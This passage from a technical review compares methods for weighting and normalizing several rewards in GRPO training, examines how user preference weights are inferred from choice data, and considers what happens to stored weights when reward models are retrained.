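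Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language removed most of the difference between GRPO and MO-GRPO. In translation to Chinese without the penalty, Llama wrote something other than Chinese 69% of the time after GRPO training and 6% after MO-GRPO training. With the penalty, these rates fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the win rates against the starting model were 71.5% and 74.0%.

A third experiment rewarded a Qwen model for following instructions, as scored by a reward model, and for matching the length of a reference answer. Ichihara and colleagues expected these rewards to conflict because the reward model gives long answers higher scores. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, while GRPO raised the instruction-following score by 0.26 points and lowered the length score by 0.06. The researchers consider it best to stay close to the starting model when two important rewards conflict.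 A developer who meant the weights to apply to the raw scores would prefer GRPO's result.

### Weights that adjust to meet a target

In Constrained GRPO (Girgis and colleagues), the developer sets targets instead of fixed weights, such as requiring a driving policy to stay within the drivable area in 99% of cases. The weight on a constraint rises while the policy violates it too often and falls once the policy meets the target. The weights on the main reward and all the constraints sum to 1.

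Girgis and colleagues argue that the algorithm should normalize each reward before applying these weights, because otherwise every weight also affects the standard deviation of the total, and raising one weight changes the effect of all the others. However, dividing by the standard deviation scales every term within a group equally, so it can change the size of the update but not the ratios between the terms. The ratios can shift only when an update averages over groups with different standard deviations.

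One of their experiments makes the mismatch in scale between rewards easier to see. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and the researchers trained it with fixed weights on the lava penalty from 0 to 1. When they normalized the total reward, a weight of 0.01 was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost completely. When they normalized each reward separately, the agent stepped on lava gradually less often as the weight rose, and it reached the goal more often. They argue that this gradual control better reflects "the intended meaning of the weights". The cancellation described earlier may contribute to the abrupt change seen when the total is normalized. In a group where no attempt reaches the goal, all the variation in reward can come from the lava penalty, and a weight of 0.01 then has the same effect as a weight of 1.

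They also trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes. One fixed set of weights gave 0.25 to each of four rewards, and another gave 0.8 to staying within the drivable area. When they normalized the total reward, switching from the first set to the second raised compliance in real scenes from 62.5% to 64.3%. When they normalized each reward separately, compliance rose from 66.1% to 76.5%, so the weight had much more effect. All of these models complied less often than the model before reinforcement learning, which complied 78.9% of the time. With adjustable weights, compliance reached 88.7% when they normalized the total and 92.8% when they normalized each reward separately.

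For grade-school math, the researchers rewarded short answers and set targets for correctness and format. The largest model solved 73% of problems with the total reward normalized and 89% with each reward normalized separately. Separate normalization also made its answers more than twice as long (257 tokens against 120), so the two methods led to different trade-offs. Separate normalization came closer to the purpose of the targets, which was to keep the model from giving up correctness for brevity.

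These results support using separate normalization to make training respond to weight adjustments. They provide less support for using it to preserve a stated exchange rate, because the developer states a target rate and lets the algorithm find whatever weights achieve it.

### GDPO and the length weight

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up. It then normalizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts to keep update size stable.

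Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately because normalizing the total can hide differences between responses. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-fail rewards, and one response fails both. If the algorithm normalizes the total, the advantages are the same whether the other response passes one test or both. If it normalizes each reward separately, the advantages are twice as large when that response passes both tests as when it passes one. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for continuous scores in *BalCapRL*, a study of image captioning. When the algorithm normalizes the total and the competing responses stay the same, any two responses with equal totals have the same advantage. The researchers treat this as a loss of information, and separate normalization improved their captions.

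However, responses with equal weighted sums are supposed to rank equally. A method that ranks one above another is applying a different trade-off, even if that trade-off leads to better captions.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight changes behavior as intended. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

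Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the rate moved by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. The changes didn't always go in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly led to more answers over the limit on AIME with both methods. On the easier MATH problems, that weight had this effect only with GDPO.

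Liu and colleagues explain that keeping answers short is much easier than solving the problems, so the model learns it first regardless of the weight. Length scores reached their maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness temporarily fell.

The raw exchange rate suggests a further explanation. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p_short if it writes a short answer and p_long if it writes a long one. With a length weight of w, the expected totals are p_short + w and p_long, so a long answer is worthwhile only if

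p_long − p_short > w

At a length weight of 1, exceeding the limit never raises the weighted reward. At 0.5, it does so only if the extra length raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. Before training, the model exceeded the limit on 86% of its AIME answers and got 55% right. After GDPO training with a length weight of 1, it exceeded the limit on 0.2% and still got 53% right. On average, the extra length had added little accuracy, so few problems are likely to meet the higher thresholds. A policy that follows the weights exactly could therefore behave much the same at 1 and 0.5. These thresholds apply to a raw weighted sum and are only approximate for GDPO, whose effective weights depend on the spreads of the rewards.

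To put correctness first, Liu and colleagues replaced the length reward with a conditional one. An answer earns it only if it is both short and correct, so a short wrong answer earns nothing. The expected totals become p_short(1 + w) and p_long, and a long answer is worthwhile if

p_long / p_short > 1 + w

Suppose a short answer to a hard problem has a 20% chance of being correct and a long one has a 50% chance. At a length weight of 1, the short answer has the higher expected reward under the original rewards (1.2 versus 0.5), but the long answer has the higher expected reward under the conditional reward (0.5 versus 0.4).

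At a length weight of 1, switching to the conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and its share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of long answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers with both methods. The conditional reward therefore made the weight a more predictable control, but it also changed what the weight means, since a weight of 0.25 now gives a correct answer a 25% bonus for being short.

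*What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. In its training logs, four variants of separate normalization failed to beat a simpler combined reward. The logs are weak evidence against separate normalization itself, because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

### The case for normalizing the total

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed argued for the opposite order in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (October 2026). Their method, preference-conditioned A-GRPO, trains one controller for a hybrid truck to follow many weight vectors. For each group, the algorithm draws a weight vector at random and gives it to the controller as an input. The weights cover six costs, including fuel use, battery aging and exhaust emissions. The battery must also finish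 each trip within 0.2 percentage points of a 55% charge.

Rownak and colleagues prove that normalizing the total cost preserves the requested weights, while normalizing each cost separately replaces them with weights proportional to wᵢ/sᵢ, where wᵢ is the requested weight on cost i and sᵢ is that cost's standard deviation. This leaves the weights unchanged only if every cost with a non-zero weight has the same standard deviation. If all the standard deviations differ, the weights are preserved only when one cost has all the weight. For example, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.36 and 0.64.

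The distortion also has a proven limit. No weight can change by more than a factor of the largest spread divided by the smallest, which is 5 in this example. This limit depends on the current policy, so it can change during training.

Separate normalization also disturbs the balance between the costs and the penalty for missing the battery target. When the researchers tried it, the final battery charge was up to 0.3 percentage points above the permitted range, and the solutions varied little with the requested weights. Part of the difference between the two orders could be chance, because the researchers trained each of these modified versions only once, and results for their main method varied noticeably between ten runs. On one driving cycle, the main method met the battery target for an average of 23 of 32 weight vectors, although one representative run met it for all 32.

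The proof applies to any use of GRPO, including with language models, because it depends only on the arithmetic of the advantages. The experiment covered only truck powertrains with a strict end-of-trip target. The researchers also divided each cost by a fixed reference value before training, so the weights already applied to comparable units. Learned reward models usually lack such units.

Evidence from language models is more mixed. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted total and changes only its divisor. It computes the divisor from the correlations between the rewards, so a reward with a large scale can't dominate it. Every response in a group still has the same divisor, which leaves the exchange rate between the rewards unchanged. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all tests, averaged over four coding benchmarks.

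| Model size (billions of parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

GRPO and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller models, and CorrGRPO did best at every size. Separate normalization therefore wasn't necessary for good results on these tasks. Liang and colleagues also found that neither GDPO nor GRPO on summed rewards was consistently better when they trained three models to answer science questions. GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points higher for one model, 0.1 higher for another and 0.7 lower for the third. Liang and colleagues describe GDPO as a form of implicit reward weighting, which fits the formula wᵢ/sᵢ.

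### Two meanings of a faithful weight

Rownak and colleagues consider a weight faithful if it keeps its value in units of cost. Ichihara and colleagues want each reward to have a similar influence on training, whatever its scale, and Girgis and colleagues want a change in a weight to have a proportionate effect on the standardized rewards. The first criterion agrees with the other two only when all the rewards have the same spread.

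When rewards have meaningful units, the exchange rate between them is the better standard for judging whether the weights are preserved. If one reward counts grams of pollution and another counts dollars, a developer can decide how many dollars a gram is worth. Normalizing each reward would replace that decision with a ratio of standard deviations.

The exchange rate between the raw outputs of two learned reward models can be an accident of training. If their spreads are very different, trading them one-to-one preserves the weights the developer entered, but probably not the trade-off the developer intended. Normalizing each reward separately corrects this mismatch, but the correction differs between prompts and changes during training, so the weights no longer describe a single trade-off. Better benchmark scores don't show which method is more faithful to the requested trade-off, because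 a policy may perform better under one that nobody requested.

A developer can correct the scales without this drift by standardizing each reward with fixed statistics and normalizing only the total within each group. Some differences between prompts would remain, because the total's standard deviation would still vary.

Ichihara and colleagues tested fixed scales in their translation task, using means and standard deviations from 2021 data. The model didn't exploit the readability reward, and MO-GRPO performed only slightly better than the fixed scales. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. But fixed scales have to be measured before training, and the right values depend on the text. Other translation datasets had different statistics, and the researchers warn that this mismatch makes training unstable.

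## Can weights inferred for different users be compared or exchanged?

In the training experiments, someone stated the weights for the algorithm to follow. Personalized systems often infer weights instead, from a user's choices between pairs of responses. If a system infers a helpfulness weight of 0.75 for one user and 0.5 for another, the first user may care more about helpfulness, but the gap could also come from how carefully each user answered, which responses each of them saw, or how the system scaled the rewards.

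### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose a user compares responses A and B. Let d₁ be A's lead over B in helpfulness and d₂ its lead in harmlessness, either of which can be negative. The usual method puts a weighted sum of these differences into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user picks A) = σ(θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂)

This is logistic regression, with reward differences as the inputs and choices as the outcomes. An algorithm finds the coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ that make the user's recorded choices most probable. If the user picks the more helpful of two equally harmless responses 88% of the time when it leads by one unit, θ₁ is 2. If they pick the more harmless of two equally helpful responses 73% of the time when it leads, also by one unit, θ₂ is 1.

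Because the reward models stay fixed, the algorithm only has to estimate a few weights. PReF, the system in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 answers. After each answer, it shows the user the pair of responses for which the user's preference is most uncertain.

With so few answers, the regression needs a penalty on large coefficients. Without one, the coefficients of a user who never contradicts themselves would keep growing, like the scores of an overtrained reward model. PReF adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, which keeps them finite but shrinks a coefficient more when the answers contain less information about it.

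Suppose two users value helpfulness and harmlessness equally and differ only in how many questions they answer. The reward differences they see have a standard deviation of 1 in helpfulness and 0.3 in harmlessness, and the penalty coefficient is 1. For a user who answers 20 questions, the helpfulness coefficient shrinks to about 83% of its true value and the harmlessness coefficient to about 31%, so the fitted exchange rate is 2.7 instead of 1. For a user who answers 200 questions, the fitted rate is 1.2.

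*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) has a separate method for choices without noise, which is used when a language model does the choosing. The method accepts any weights that agree with every choice, subject to a limit on their total size. If the chooser prefers one extra unit of helpfulness to one of harmlessness, but prefers three units of harmlessness to one of helpfulness, the helpfulness weight can be anywhere between 1 and 3 times the harmlessness weight. The choices narrow down the ratio of the weights but don't constrain their overall size.

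### Choice consistency

Noisy choices do determine the size of the coefficients, but the size mixes two things together. Let v₁ and v₂ be the user's weights, scaled to sum to 1, and let c be their choice consistency, meaning how reliably they pick the response with the higher total. Then

P(user picks A) = σ(c · (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂))

The regression can estimate only the products θ₁ = cv₁ and θ₂ = cv₂. Users with coefficients of (2, 1) and (0.5, 0.25) both have weights of about 0.67 and 0.33, but the first user's consistency c is 3 and the second's is 0.75. The table shows how often each user would pick a response that scores one unit higher on helpfulness.

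| Harmlessness given up | User with (2, 1) | User with (0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 88% | 62% |
| 1 unit | 73% | 56% |
| 2 units | 50% | 50% |
| 3 units | 27% | 44% |

Both users are indifferent to gaining one unit of helpfulness and losing two units of harmlessness, so they have the same exchange rate. But the first user's choices change more sharply around that point.

Researchers who study choices between products, transport routes or medical treatments have known about this problem for decades. Swait and Louviere addressed it in 1993, and *Guidance or Misdirection?*, a 2026 study of health preferences, cites them and calls the problem the scale-taste confound. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that analysts often describe the consistency parameter as "normalized to 1" when they are estimating the preferences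 multiplied by that parameter.

Ratios of coefficients do not depend on c, which cancels in the division. In transport research, dividing the coefficient for travel time by the coefficient for cost gives the amount a traveler would pay to save a minute. A careless traveler and a careful one can have the same willingness to pay, even if the careful traveler's coefficients are all four times as large.

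The cancellation works only if a user is equally consistent across all their choices. Suppose a user reads carefully when two responses differ in helpfulness but skims when they differ in harmlessness. If each comparison in the data varies only one quality, the harmlessness coefficient will be too small relative to the helpfulness coefficient. Comparisons that trade one quality against the other are more reliable evidence, because a user who is indifferent between two responses picks each half the time, however consistent they are.

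The size of the coefficients also matters if a developer uses them directly as weights in training. With the same KL coefficient, the user with (0.5, 0.25) would get a policy closer to the starting model than the user with (2, 1), perhaps only because they rushed through the questions. Dividing each user's coefficients by their sum removes this difference.

### Do users differ in taste or in consistency?

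Some researchers have argued that much of the apparent variation in people's preferences is variation in how consistently they choose. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* takes up this argument with a model in which both the weights and the consistency vary between people, and tests it on ten datasets. Hess and Rose object that such a model can't separate the two. If only consistency varied, all the coefficients would rise and fall together from person to person. A model that lets the coefficients vary and correlate freely already allows for this pattern, which could equally come from people who care strongly about several things. Hess and Rose attribute any better fit of the newer models to more flexible distributions.

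Their objection applies to unexplained variation, so researchers can still test whether something they observe, such as the difficulty of a question, affects how consistently people choose. *Guidance or Misdirection?* uses this approach to examine whether giving respondents feedback changes their tastes or only their consistency. According to *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a recent review found that most published studies of differences in health preferences did not control for differences in consistency.

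To compare two groups, analysts fit separate coefficients to each. They then fit one shared set of coefficients to both groups, multiplying the whole set by a single number for one of them. If the joint model fits almost as well as the separate ones, they conclude that the groups make the same trade-offs and differ only in how consistently they choose.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show how this test can mislead. People who choose at random have true coefficients of zero, and zero is a multiple of any set of coefficients. An analyst may therefore conclude that random choosers have the same preferences as everyone else but choose much less consistently. Davis and colleagues confirmed the problem in 5,000 simulated datasets and illustrated it with a survey about compensating for damage to marine wildlife, in which 68 of 318 respondents appeared to have chosen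 at random. They recommend reporting each group's multiplier along with the rescaled coefficients, so that readers can see which preferences are too weak to distinguish from noise.

### Forcing the weights to sum to 1

Dividing the coefficients by their sum after fitting preserves their ratios. Some systems instead require the weights to sum to 1 during the fit. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a set of reward dimensions shared by all users and gives each user non-negative weights that sum to 1. It puts the weighted sum directly into the Bradley-Terry formula, with no separate parameter for how consistent the user's choices are.

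This can distort the ratio. Suppose half of a user's comparisons differ only in helpfulness, by one unit, and half differ only in harmlessness, also by one unit. With unlimited data, the best constrained weights w and 1 − w satisfy

σ(w) − σ(1 − w) = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is how often the user picks the more helpful response and p₂ how often they pick the more harmless one. A single free weight generally can't reproduce both rates, so the fit reproduces the difference between them. The table shows the result for three users who all have an exchange rate of 2.

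| True coefficients | Choice rates | Weights after an unconstrained fit, divided by their sum | Weights from the constrained fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 62%, 56% | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.37 |
| 2, 1 | 88%, 73% | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| 8, 4 | 99.97%, 98.2% | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.54, 0.46 |

The constrained weights imply exchange rates of about 1.7, 4.6 and 1.2. The most consistent user appears to be the most evenly balanced because they pick the better response almost always, and nearly equally often, on either quality.

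LoRe learns its reward dimensions together with the weights, so training can scale the dimensions to suit the typical user's consistency. But all users share these dimensions, so those who are much more or less consistent than average can still get distorted weights. A developer can avoid this by fitting a consistency parameter for each user, or by fitting the weights without requiring them to sum to one and dividing them by their sum afterwards.

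*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness. Users in PRISM, a large dataset of human feedback on language models, have only 5.7 conversations on average, so a single estimate of someone's weights can look more certain than it is. The paper's method represents each user as a probability distribution and derives the weights, which still sum to 1, from that distribution's distance to a set of shared preference styles.

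During training, the method also moves the predicted probability toward 50% when the reward dimensions disagree about a pair. For example, if A leads by 2 on one dimension and trails by 1 on another, equal weights predict that the user picks A 59% of the time, instead of 62% under the ordinary formula. The adjustment disappears when all the weight is on one dimension. It makes predictions more cautious, but it also assumes that users with more evenly spread weights choose less consistently, which is wrong for someone with balanced tastes who always chooses carefully.

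### Normalizing each user's examples separately

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation multiplies its fitted coefficient by the same number, since

θ₁d₁ = (θ₁s₁) · (d₁/s₁)

If the system computes the standard deviations from each user's own examples, users with identical preferences can get different weights. Suppose two users both value one raw unit of helpfulness as much as one raw unit of harmlessness:

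| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on raw rewards | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness in the user's examples | 1 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of harmlessness in the user's examples | 1 | 1 |
| Weights on normalized rewards | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |

The second user may have asked harder questions, on which the responses differed more in helpfulness. That user's weights of 0.75 and 0.25 correctly predict their choices when the system divides helpfulness by 3. The error comes from comparing those weights with the first user's, or applying them on the first user's scale.

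Both users would reject a response that gains one raw unit of helpfulness and loses two of harmlessness. But with the second user's weights on the first user's scale, the response gains 0.75 and loses 0.5, so the system would choose it.

Normalizing rewards separately for each user can also hide a real difference between users. Suppose a third user values a unit of helpfulness three times as much as a unit of harmlessness, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores in their examples have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their normalized weights are then 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the first user's. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation recovers the raw exchange rate in all these cases, but only if the system has stored the standard deviations.

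Spread is likely to differ between users when a system chooses its questions adaptively, as PReF does, because each user then sees different pairs. PReF doesn't normalize rewards on each user's answers, but *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) normalizes features on each user's adaptation set, the small collection of choices used to compute that user's weights. This is meant to keep examples with large values from dominating the calculation.

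The weights in Luo and colleagues' method also differ from regression coefficients in that each depends on how well one dimension predicts the user's choices by itself. The method extracts many reward dimensions from a large preference dataset and gives each a weight proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss measures the dimension's prediction error. A dimension that always scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69, and one that predicts every choice with near certainty has a loss close to 0, so the second gets only about twice the weight of the first. A higher weight means that a dimension fits the user's choices better, but the ratio of two weights isn't the exchange rate implied by those choices.

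### Learned reward dimensions have no fixed axes

When people choose the reward dimensions in advance, each weight at least applies to a named quality, such as helpfulness. LoRe and PReF instead learn the dimensions from many users' choices, and different sets of dimensions can produce exactly the same predictions.

Take the ordinary rewards r₁ and r₂, and replace the second with their sum, so that s₁ = r₁ and s₂ = r₁ + r₂. Every weighted sum of the old pair is also a weighted sum of the new one:

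0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ = 0.4s₁ + 0.3s₂

0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂ = −0.4s₁ + 0.7s₂

The first reward is the same in both versions, but its weight falls from 0.7 to 0.4 for one user and from 0.3 to −0.4 for the other, who now appears to dislike helpfulness. Both users' totals are unchanged for every response, so no choice they make could show which version is right.

The same holds for any invertible change of dimensions, meaning one that can be undone. If a matrix M turns the rewards R into MR, then multiplying the transposed weights wᵀ by the inverse of M gives

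(wᵀM⁻¹)(MR) = wᵀR

Shenfeld and colleagues encountered this ambiguity while training PReF, when either the weights or the rewards became very large. They penalized squared weights to discourage extreme values, but rotating the dimensions doesn't change the sum of squares, so the penalty can't determine the directions of the axes.

Requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1, as LoRe does, rules out many changes of dimensions but not all of them. Suppose every user's weight on the first reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Training could replace the two rewards with the total rewards of the two most extreme users:

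s₁ = 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ and s₂ = 0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂

A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then has weights of 1 and 0, and a user with 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.75 and 0.25. Each user's weights are still non-negative and sum to 1, and every prediction is the same. Whether a user looks moderate or extreme therefore depends on which version training happened to produce.

### Do individual weights improve predictions?

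A system can assign every user a different weight vector even if the differences are mostly noise. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a method to check for this. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

weights of user u = shared weights + personal deviation of user u

The method learns the reward dimensions, the shared weights and all the deviations together, with separate penalties on the shared and personal parts. Weights can be negative, so one user can like what another dislikes. Setting every deviation to zero leaves one reward model for everyone, and the loss in accuracy shows how much the personal parts contributed. The researchers compare only total rewards, which don't depend on the choice of dimensions.

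The experiments used two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries. The Community Alignment sample had 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each. On this sample, the method predicted unseen choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the original reward model, which was right 64% of the time. Setting every user's deviations from the shared weights to zero changed the method's accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the shared weights accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

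Removing the penalty on the deviations made no difference, and neither did restricting the analysis to users with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 new users, the shared weights alone were right 66.6% of the time. Adding a personal deviation lowered this to 65.4% when it was learned from 5 comparisons and to 66.1% when it was learned from 50. The researchers also found no reliable gain from personal deviations on PRISM.

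A method that can't detect individual preferences would also find none, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on 60 artificial users who judged the same 1,200 responses, each with assigned likes and dislikes among ten concepts. In one run, a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. A user's own weights were on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, compared with a difference of about zero on the real data.

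They also planted a preference in the PRISM data by dividing users into two groups with opposite tastes. Test accuracy rose from 54% to about 83% without more data per user. The planted preferences were strong, so users may still have individual preferences that are weaker or that the reward model's internal features don't capture. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences rather than someone else's.

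The researchers defined each artificial user's weights on standardized concept scores, but the standard deviations of the raw scores differed by up to a factor of five. Some pairs of users whose weights looked distinct were nearly identical on the raw scale, so the researchers checked for differences on that scale instead.

The study also weakens earlier evidence for individual weights. LoRe's released code formatted the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy on unseen choices fell from about 98% to 59%, roughly the level of the original reward model. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so its weights largely reflect the quirks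 of each user's training examples.

Individual weights seem to help more with images than with text. Bai, Hu and colleagues (*Personalize at Test Time*, 2026) fitted weights for 631 users of an image-generation website and tested them on 50 unseen choices per user. Their full method predicted about 77% of the choices correctly, and individual weights beat shared ones by 5.5 to 7.9 points, depending on how much data the users had provided. People may differ more in visual taste than in what they want from a written answer, but the two studies also used different reward dimensions and fitting methods.

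### Good predictions with the wrong weights

Bai and colleagues also tested whether their fitting method could recover known weights. They invented five users with preferences over five image scores, including colorfulness, fit to the prompt and two scores trained on human choices. For each user, they standardized the scores, labeled 100 image pairs by which image had the higher weighted sum, and fitted weights to those labels. They repeated this three times with new images. The fitted weights predicted 89% to 91% of the choices on unseen pairs.

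The weights themselves were less accurate. This table shows one user for whom the predictions were 90.7% correct:

| Image score | True weight | Average fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (fit to the prompt) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Aesthetics | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Colorfulness | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| HPS (trained on human choices) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| PickScore (trained on human choices) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The user's true weight on CLIP is almost twice that on PickScore, but the fitted weights put PickScore slightly ahead. This is probably because the scores overlap. PickScore and HPS are both modified versions of CLIP, so shifting weight from one to another changes few choices. The labels contained no noise, so careless answers can't explain the error.

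Bai and colleagues measured the similarity between true and fitted weights by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The cosines ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, but vectors with only positive entries tend to have high cosines regardless of fit. The lowest value was for a user with equal weights on all five scores. The cosine between that user's true weights and those of the user in the table is also 0.87, so the fitting error for this user was as large as the difference between two of the invented users.

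### When is a comparison between users legitimate?

Two users' exchange rates can be compared if the same reward models scored both users' examples on the same scale and the fit let each user's consistency vary. If the system normalizes rewards, it should use one reference sample for everyone or convert the weights back to raw units before comparing them. The ratios also need error margins. If each coefficient in (2, 1) has an independent standard error of 0.2, a 95% interval for the exchange rate runs from about 1.3 to 3.4. With the same errors, coefficients of (0.5, 0.25) are compatible with any rate above about 0.3, and even with a slight dislike of harmlessness. Both pairs have a ratio of 2, but the second estimate is so imprecise that it provides almost no evidence that the users agree.

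A larger coefficient doesn't show that one user cares more about helpfulness than another, because it could mean that the user's choices are more consistent. Choices can show how much harmlessness each user would give up for helpfulness, but not which user cares more about being satisfied. A developer balancing several users' interests has to decide on other grounds how much each person counts.

With learned reward dimensions, a developer can compare users' total rewards on a common set of response pairs. Eldagla and colleagues found this more reliable than comparing directions in the reward model's internal features. When they fitted shared weights to two separate halves of the users, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their reward differences had a correlation of 0.92 and predicted choices about equally well.

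A developer can test whether two users' weights are interchangeable by predicting each user's unseen choices with the other's weights. If accuracy doesn't fall, swapping the weights does little harm on pairs like those in the test. The test pairs need to include the trade-offs that matter, such as an image that fits the prompt better but has a lower PickScore, because almost any positive weights predict the same choice on pairs where the rewards agree.

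## What happens to stored weights when a reward model or policy is replaced?

A personalized system may keep a user's weights for years while its developer retrains the reward models and releases new policies. Suppose a user has saved weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, so one unit of helpfulness is worth 1.5 units of harmlessness. The developer then replaces only the harmlessness model. The relationship between the new harmlessness scores and the old ones determines whether any weights can still express the user's trade-off.

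### A rescaled copy of the old reward

Suppose the new harmlessness score is always twice the old one plus 3. With the saved weights, harmlessness would count twice as much as before. Dividing its weight by 2 restores the old trade-off exactly. The weights become 0.6 and 0.2 or, if they must sum to 1, 0.75 and 0.25 with the KL coefficient multiplied by 1.25.

The developer can check whether the new model is a rescaled copy of the old one by scoring the same responses with both and subtracting each prompt's average from each model's scores. If it is, plotting the two sets of scores against each other gives a straight line through the origin, and the slope is the conversion factor.

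### A curved version of the old reward

Now suppose the new model scores harmlessness from 0 to 10, and each new score is 10 · σ(old score). Near an old score of 0, one old unit equals about 2.5 new units, so the matching weight is 0.4/2.5, or 0.16. Near an old score of 2, one old unit equals only about 1.05 new units, so the matching weight is about 0.38.

With a harmlessness weight of 0.16, the new system matches the old one on some choices but not others. The old system always rejected a change that gained half a unit of helpfulness and lost one unit of harmlessness, because this added 0.3 to the weighted total and subtracted 0.4. If harmlessness falls from 0.5 to −0.5 on the old scale, the new score drops by 2.45 points, which subtracts 0.39, so the new system also rejects the change. If harmlessness falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the new score drops by only 1.07 points, which subtracts 0.17,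 so the new system accepts it.

The developer can convert the new scores back to the old scale, since no single weight fixes this. Dividing the new score by 10 and taking the log-odds recovers the old score exactly, and the saved weights then work as before. Rounding makes the recovered scores less precise near the ends of the scale. If the new model reports one decimal place, the step from 9.8 to 9.9 corresponds to 0.7 units on the old scale.

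When the developer doesn't know the curve, they can estimate it by matching percentiles. Exam boards use this method to compare different versions of a test, as Kolen (1988) explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*. For example, a score of 20 on one version of the ACT mathematics test, used in US college admissions, had about the same percentile rank as a 17 on another, so examiners would treat the two scores as equivalent. Matching percentiles takes more data than estimating a straight line. For rewards, it also requires that the same curve apply to every prompt, which may not hold if scores shift by different amounts on different prompts.

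### A model that judges different things

Suppose the new harmlessness model also penalizes rudeness. Two answers are equally helpful, but one is blunt and slightly safer, while the other is polite and slightly riskier. The old model scored the blunt answer higher, but the new model scores the polite one higher. Because helpfulness is tied, any positive weight on the new reward reverses the old choice. A weight of zero ignores harmlessness. A negative weight would restore the old choice here, but it would reverse the choice on equally helpful pairs where the two models agree.

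Converting the scores doesn't help either, because the polite answer still scores highest under any increasing function. The developer could recover the old trade-off only if another reward in the set measured politeness and could cancel its effect.

Exam boards face the same limit. Kolen notes that equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content. *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) lists four requirements for equated scores, which it credits to the psychometrician William Angoff. The two tests must measure the same ability, the conversion must not depend on the data used to derive it, the converted scores must be interchangeable, and the conversion must be the same in both directions. If a new reward model penalizes rudeness and the old one did not, the two fail the first requirement.

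### What changes when developers retrain a reward model?

The smallest possible update is to retrain the same reward model with a different random seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size that differed only in their seeds. At the largest size, the models averaged 71.4% accuracy at predicting human preferences between summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across models. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Agreement fell further when they trained a policy against one of the models, especially with a weak KL penalty.

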